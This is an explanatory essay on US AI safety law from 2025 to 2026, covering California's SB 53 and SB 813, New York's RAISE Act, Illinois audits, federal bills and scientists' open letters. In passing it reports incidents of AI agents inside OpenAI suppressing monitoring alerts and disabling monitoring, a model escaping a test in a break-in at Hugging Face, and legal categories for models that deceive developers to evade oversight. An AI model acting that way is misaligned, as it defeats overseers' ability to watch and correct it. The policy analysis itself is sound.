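The expert group that Newsom announced on the day of the veto published its final report on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who, with Gillian Hadfield, had proposed a national register of large models in 2023. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), the report's principles included basing policy on empirical research and making AI systems more transparent. The group also favoured incident reports, whistleblower protection and checks by outside experts, but didn't endorse any particular bill.

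This approach suits a field in which nobody can yet define a safe model. If companies have to disclose what they test and what goes wrong, legislators will know more when they decide whether to go further. It also addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 wasn't based on enough evidence. But it works only if there is time to collect the evidence, and the four professors who wrote to him in 2024 warned that some catastrophic risks might be only years away.

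### SB 53

Scott Wiener wrote many of the group's ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Schwarcz and Wolff recount that Wiener told NBC News SB 1047 had been "more of a liability-focused bill" and SB 53 was more about transparency.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Including them helps the threshold keep up with newer methods, but it doesn't count the computing that a finished model uses to reason before it replies.

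Suppose SB 53 covers Heron, the imaginary model from the licensing scheme, and its developer has annual revenue above $500 million. The company must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using them internally. When it releases Heron, it must also publish the model's intended uses, a summary of its risk assessments, and how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

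SB 53 defines a catastrophe more clearly than SB 1047 did. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 also requires the company to follow its own framework. This makes the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024 partly enforceable, and enforcing those promises was much of the professors' case for SB 1047. But the company writes the framework, and SB 53 sets no limit on the risk it may accept, whereas SB 1047 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

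The penalties are small. Only the attorney general can seek them, and they are capped at $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025), less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company covered by the heaviest duties. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process, according to a California Assembly analysis. An earlier version of the bill had also required outside audits from 2030. SB 1047 would have let the state seek up to $30 million from Heron's developer for a first violation.

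SB 53 is nevertheless easier to enforce in one way. The final version of SB 1047 allowed penalties only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that under SB 53, a company can owe a fine just for failing to publish its framework. The state can therefore act before a disaster, though the fines are small for a rich company.

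The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company whose safety claim was careful and honest but wrong therefore pays no fine under SB 53. The 2024 consensus paper didn't say what should happen in that case.

Whistleblowers did gain a right to sue employers that retaliate against them. The protection covers employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing these risks. Legislators removed contractors from it, whereas SB 1047 would have protected contractors and a much wider range of staff.

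### Which incidents must a company report?

Under AGORA's text of SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Schwarcz and Wolff welcome this kind of reporting because insurers and governments could use the data to measure risks. They think California was wise to choose reporting over liability.

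The benefit depends on which incidents developers have to report, and the law defines these narrowly. The theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A loss of control counts only if it leads to death, injury or what the law defines as a catastrophe. According to the California Assembly, late changes limited some categories to incidents that had caused harm.

The break-in at Hugging Face physically hurt nobody and surely caused less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under the category for models that deceive their developer to get round its controls or monitoring. That category requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe and excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out.

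A later disclosure fits better. Boone reports that OpenAI found in October 2026 that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. Whether the law required a report would depend on whether the agents had used deception and how much they had increased the risk.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public may not see them. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027. Insurers could use these summaries to estimate how often accidents happen, but not to compare developers.

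California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far. The attorney general began investigating OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued in November. The claims Xinhua describes rely on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are more useful than a $1 million fine to a state that wants a court to change a company's behaviour.

### New York and Illinois

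Hinton, Bengio and Russell don't appear to have campaigned for SB 53 as they had for SB 1047. Hinton and Bengio did support New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025.

That version was stronger than SB 53. It would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, using SB 53 as the model. The amended act drops the ban and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

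MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that an early draft of the California bill, like New York's RAISE Act, would have made large developers report critical safety incidents to the attorney general. New York's final act gives developers 72 hours to report, much less than California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which must file a statement identifying their owners. This is a modest form of registration that covers companies, not individual models.

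The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Like SB 53, it gives victims no new right to sue.

Illinois enacted a remedy that California had dropped. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to have independent audits every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 1047 would also have required yearly audits.

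### Certification in return for a shield

On 17 April 2025, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Hadfield and Lessig joined 16 other people in supporting a different California bill, SB 813, which would have removed some of the liability that developers already faced. In their letter (Fathom, 2025), they called it "the most responsive, well-designed model yet". Eight months earlier, four of the five had pointed to the lack of strict liability in SB 1047 as a sign of how little that bill demanded.

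Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, had introduced the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes how the version of that spring would have worked:

1. The attorney general would designate at least one private "multistakeholder regulatory organization", after considering its staff, its testing methods and its independence from the AI industry.
2. A developer could ask the organisation to certify a model. The organisation would check that the developer had taken "heightened care" and followed best practice, and would have a plan for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping.
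3. If somebody later sued over an injury or property damage, the defendant could defeat the claim by showing that the model was certified when the injury happened. The only exception was intentional misconduct.
4. The organisation could withdraw a certificate. The attorney general could also revoke the organisation's own designation, for example if a certified model caused significant harm.

The certificate would have worked like an optional licence. A developer could still release a model without one, but would face the usual lawsuits.

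The signatories argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could keep safety standards up to date. They liked that the standards would be public. Their letter mentions the shield only as "certain legal protections under state law", without saying how broad they were or whether the bill would be better without them. It also says that many signatories wanted further measures, though they might disagree about which.

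Under SB 813, outside experts would have judged whether a developer's precautions were good enough, whereas SB 1047's auditors would mainly have checked whether the developer was following the rules. Someone who cared most about independent checks before release might reasonably have accepted less liability in return for them, especially after the veto. But that argument isn't in the letter, so it is only a guess at what the scientists were thinking.

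### From regulatory markets to SB 813

Hadfield had helped develop the idea behind the bill. In a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets", she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, which would give them a reason to invent better ways of checking AI, including by using AI. This could ease the shortage of expert officials, because the government would have to supervise only the regulators.

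Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who had helped write a poll on it, adapted this idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He names the Hadfield and Clark paper as one of his largest sources of inspiration. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become one of the certifying organisations.

Hadfield and Clark wrote that companies "must choose a regulator". Ball's proposal and SB 813 would let a company choose none, so they offered protection from lawsuits as an incentive to volunteer. A law that made certification compulsory wouldn't need that incentive.

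Ball also had his own reasons for limiting lawsuits. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. If somebody uses a phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. Intelligence has even more uses than a phone line, so Ball thinks almost any harm might look foreseeable to a court. He imagines a world of apes where somebody finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and asks whether whoever sells the water should be liable for everything anyone ever does with it.

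The comparison is a good argument against holding a developer liable for every crime committed with its model. It is weaker for the harms in SB 1047, because a developer can test whether its model helps with requests such as making a virus and train it not to, while a phone company can't design its network to refuse them.

Ball's practical objections are stronger. He reports that only about half the money paid out in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries. Most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so developers learn little about what the law requires. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, a Chinese agent that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it hurt somebody in the United States, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue, however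 little it had contributed to the harm.

He also warns that lawsuits could in effect impose strict liability on developers of open models. A developer can always protect a closed model better than one whose weights anyone can download, so a court might treat open release as careless in itself.

### Would the shield weaken deterrence?

The shield might give a developer good reason to pay for the $50 million testing programme. Suppose the developer faces $100 million a year in expected damages if it doesn't run the programme. If an organisation required the programme before certifying the model, the developer would spend $50 million and avoid the $100 million.

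If a second organisation offered the same protection after checks costing $5 million, the company would save $45 million by going there instead. The expected harm would remain $100 million a year, and the victims would bear all of it.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that this sort of competition would tempt certifiers to lower their standards to attract customers, and that certified developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for new dangers. The shield would also discourage a business from examining a certified product, because the business would be liable only for intentional misconduct. For example, a company could notice serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars and put them on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue the company or the developer. The committee thought SB 1047 would have set a minimum for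 safety, whereas SB 813 would set a maximum, because developers would do just enough to stay certified.

Ball had anticipated the problem of lax certifiers. If the government revoked a certifier's licence, every company it had certified would lose its protection, so careful companies would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But officials would have to notice that a certifier was lax, and the committee doubted that the attorney general could monitor certifiers closely. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence after one company's accident, because that would expose careful companies to lawsuits, and Ball himself calls the penalty "a blunt instrument".

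Ball's version of the shield was much narrower than the bill's. It covered only harm from other people's misuse of a model, and a developer would lose it for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. He also suggested legislators could limit it to smaller accidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. He thought a company should remain liable if its model escaped from a test and committed crimes, so his plan wouldn't have protected OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face. Much of the committee's criticism therefore applies more to the bill's drafting than to the idea of a shield.

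The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent plaintiffs, argued, as Weil and Arnold did, that a developer can already cite good practice in court. The group said a developer doesn't need a liability shield if the standards are good and shouldn't have one if they are bad.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

The committee's argument largely succeeded. At the hearing on 29 April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the shield with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. The person suing could rebut it with evidence. This was a large concession because claimants in negligence cases normally have to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption also covered only developers, so other businesses that used a certified model got no special protection.

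The committee then approved the bill 10 to 0, with Wiener among those in favour, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By January 2026, McNerney had rebuilt the bill around a new state commission, and the official summary no longer listed any legal protection for developers. The Senate passed it 31 to 7 on 27 January, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*. TechNet, a technology industry group that had also objected to the original bill, now complained that the new version "lacks clear incentives".

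Legislators later dropped the commission as well, and Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, an audit done to the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. The Consumer Attorneys had described existing law in much the same way.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve the private bodies | What their approval of a model would do in court |
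|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Defeat claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The attorney general | Create a presumption of reasonable care, which the claimant could overcome |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No protection listed in the official summary |
| Law signed in September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Nothing automatic, but an audit counts as evidence |

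Audits under the law are voluntary, and it explicitly doesn't require anyone to undergo one before releasing a model. The agency has until 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". A company may pay its own auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. This rule is useful, but an auditor who wants to be hired again may still be reluctant to report unfavorable findings.

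A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, auditors must register before carrying out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This compulsory register, due three years after SB 53 took effect, will list auditors rather than models.

OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would adopt its own auditing rules while international standards were still developing. It did welcome the instruction that the agency follow existing standards where practicable.

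Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law carries out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert group. The law creates a way to recognise competent auditors, but companies have little reason to use them except to help their defence in court. An audit requirement like the one in Illinois would give them a much stronger reason.

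### Congress

Bills in Congress came closer to licensing, but none became law. In December 2024, a bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney proposed an office in the Commerce Department that would review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. A company that deployed a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

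This compulsory testing isn't quite the same as licensing, because the bill doesn't set a standard that models must meet. A developer could get worrying results and still deploy its model. The department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress, possibly including licensing. That is a sensible way to prepare for the stricter system that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024, since officials would gain experience of testing before they had to refuse anyone.

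Other members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that part. The Trump administration and leading Republicans still wanted a pause on state rules when Newsom signed SB 53, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). That December, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

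A federal law that overrides state AI law could affect liability as well as safety plans. Negligence is mostly state law in the United States, so a broadly worded override might block lawsuits that people can bring today, unless Congress included a savings clause preserving them, as Gabriel Weil recommends. A narrower law could replace SB 53's reporting rules without affecting those lawsuits. SB 53 already allows California to let developers meet an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard instead of its own.

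Illinois and California passed new laws in 2026 despite the threat of federal action. When Newsom signed SB 813, he also called for strong national rules. On the same day, OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements.

### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and hundreds of others made the scientists' most drastic request, a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*.

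The statement doesn't mention licensing, registration or liability. For superintelligence, a ban would replace licensing, at least at first. With licensing, each company applies and is judged on its own evidence, but under the ban no company could go ahead until scientists and the public were satisfied about the technology as a whole.

Russell described this as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. That sounds like his 2023 request to the Senate, but this proposal also requires public support, a political test he hadn't proposed then. A company with a perfect safety case would still have to wait if most people didn't want superintelligence.

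The short statement doesn't specify who would measure scientific consensus, or how an inspector would tell a superintelligence project from work on the next ordinary model. It also doesn't cover today's models, so it can't replace licensing or liability for them.

### Evaluators and escaped models

The two letters of autumn 2026 deal with problems that had already happened. In September, Hinton and more than 100 other experts called for independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the evaluators would examine the models, any harm they had caused, and how the company trained, released and supervised them. The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the letter, is a coalition of groups that do this kind of testing and could gain business from the proposal.

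David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto professor who used to lead an evaluation team at Anthropic, signed too. He said evaluators would need deep access and protection from retaliation. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to give outside evaluators access.

This proposal is a more demanding version of the audits in the 2024 consensus paper, which also called for outsiders to have deep access from the start of development. It would help a licensing authority, because evaluators inside a company could tell officials whether its safety case was true. But the published account of the letter mentions neither licensing nor liability, and doesn't suggest that evaluators could block a release.

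On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to deal with AI systems that escape from tests. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the body would set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents. Developers would at first have to isolate such models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. Six companies had signed the White House Accord the month before, but the scientists said voluntary commitments weren't enough.

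Nichols (2026) writes in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the incident registry would eventually be public. It would fill some gaps in SB 53, because developers would report every security incident in which containment failed, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face under such a rule.

Compulsory isolation would limit what a company could do with a dangerous model before release. It would amount to licensing only if somebody had to approve the model before it left isolation, and neither news report describes such a step. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested something much closer to licensing, a "technology stability board" that would regulate the release of models as well as their testing.

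Yann LeCun didn't sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and don't show that AI threatens humanity's existence. Even if he is right, better engineering standards are a reasonable response. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was already enough to deal with rogue AI.

| Statement | Registration | Licensing | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
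| Ban on superintelligence, October 2025 | Omits it | Replaces it with a ban, for superintelligence only | Omits it |
| Evaluators inside companies, September 2026 (as reported) | Omits it, but adds outside checks | Omits it | Omits it |
| International body, October 2026 (as reported) | Adds a registry of incidents, but not of models | Adds containment standards, but no permit | Omits it |

None of the three appears to withdraw the earlier requests, and Bengio publicly supported liability insurance a month after he signed the call for a ban. The 2026 letters were about accidents during testing, for which compensation may have seemed a minor issue.

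Bengio told the Senate in 2023 that regulation would help a lot, but in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) he wrote that he didn't believe sufficient regulation was on track to arrive in time, even though the companies were asking for it. He called for a slowdown and urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading developers. He wanted some of them to join efforts like LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.
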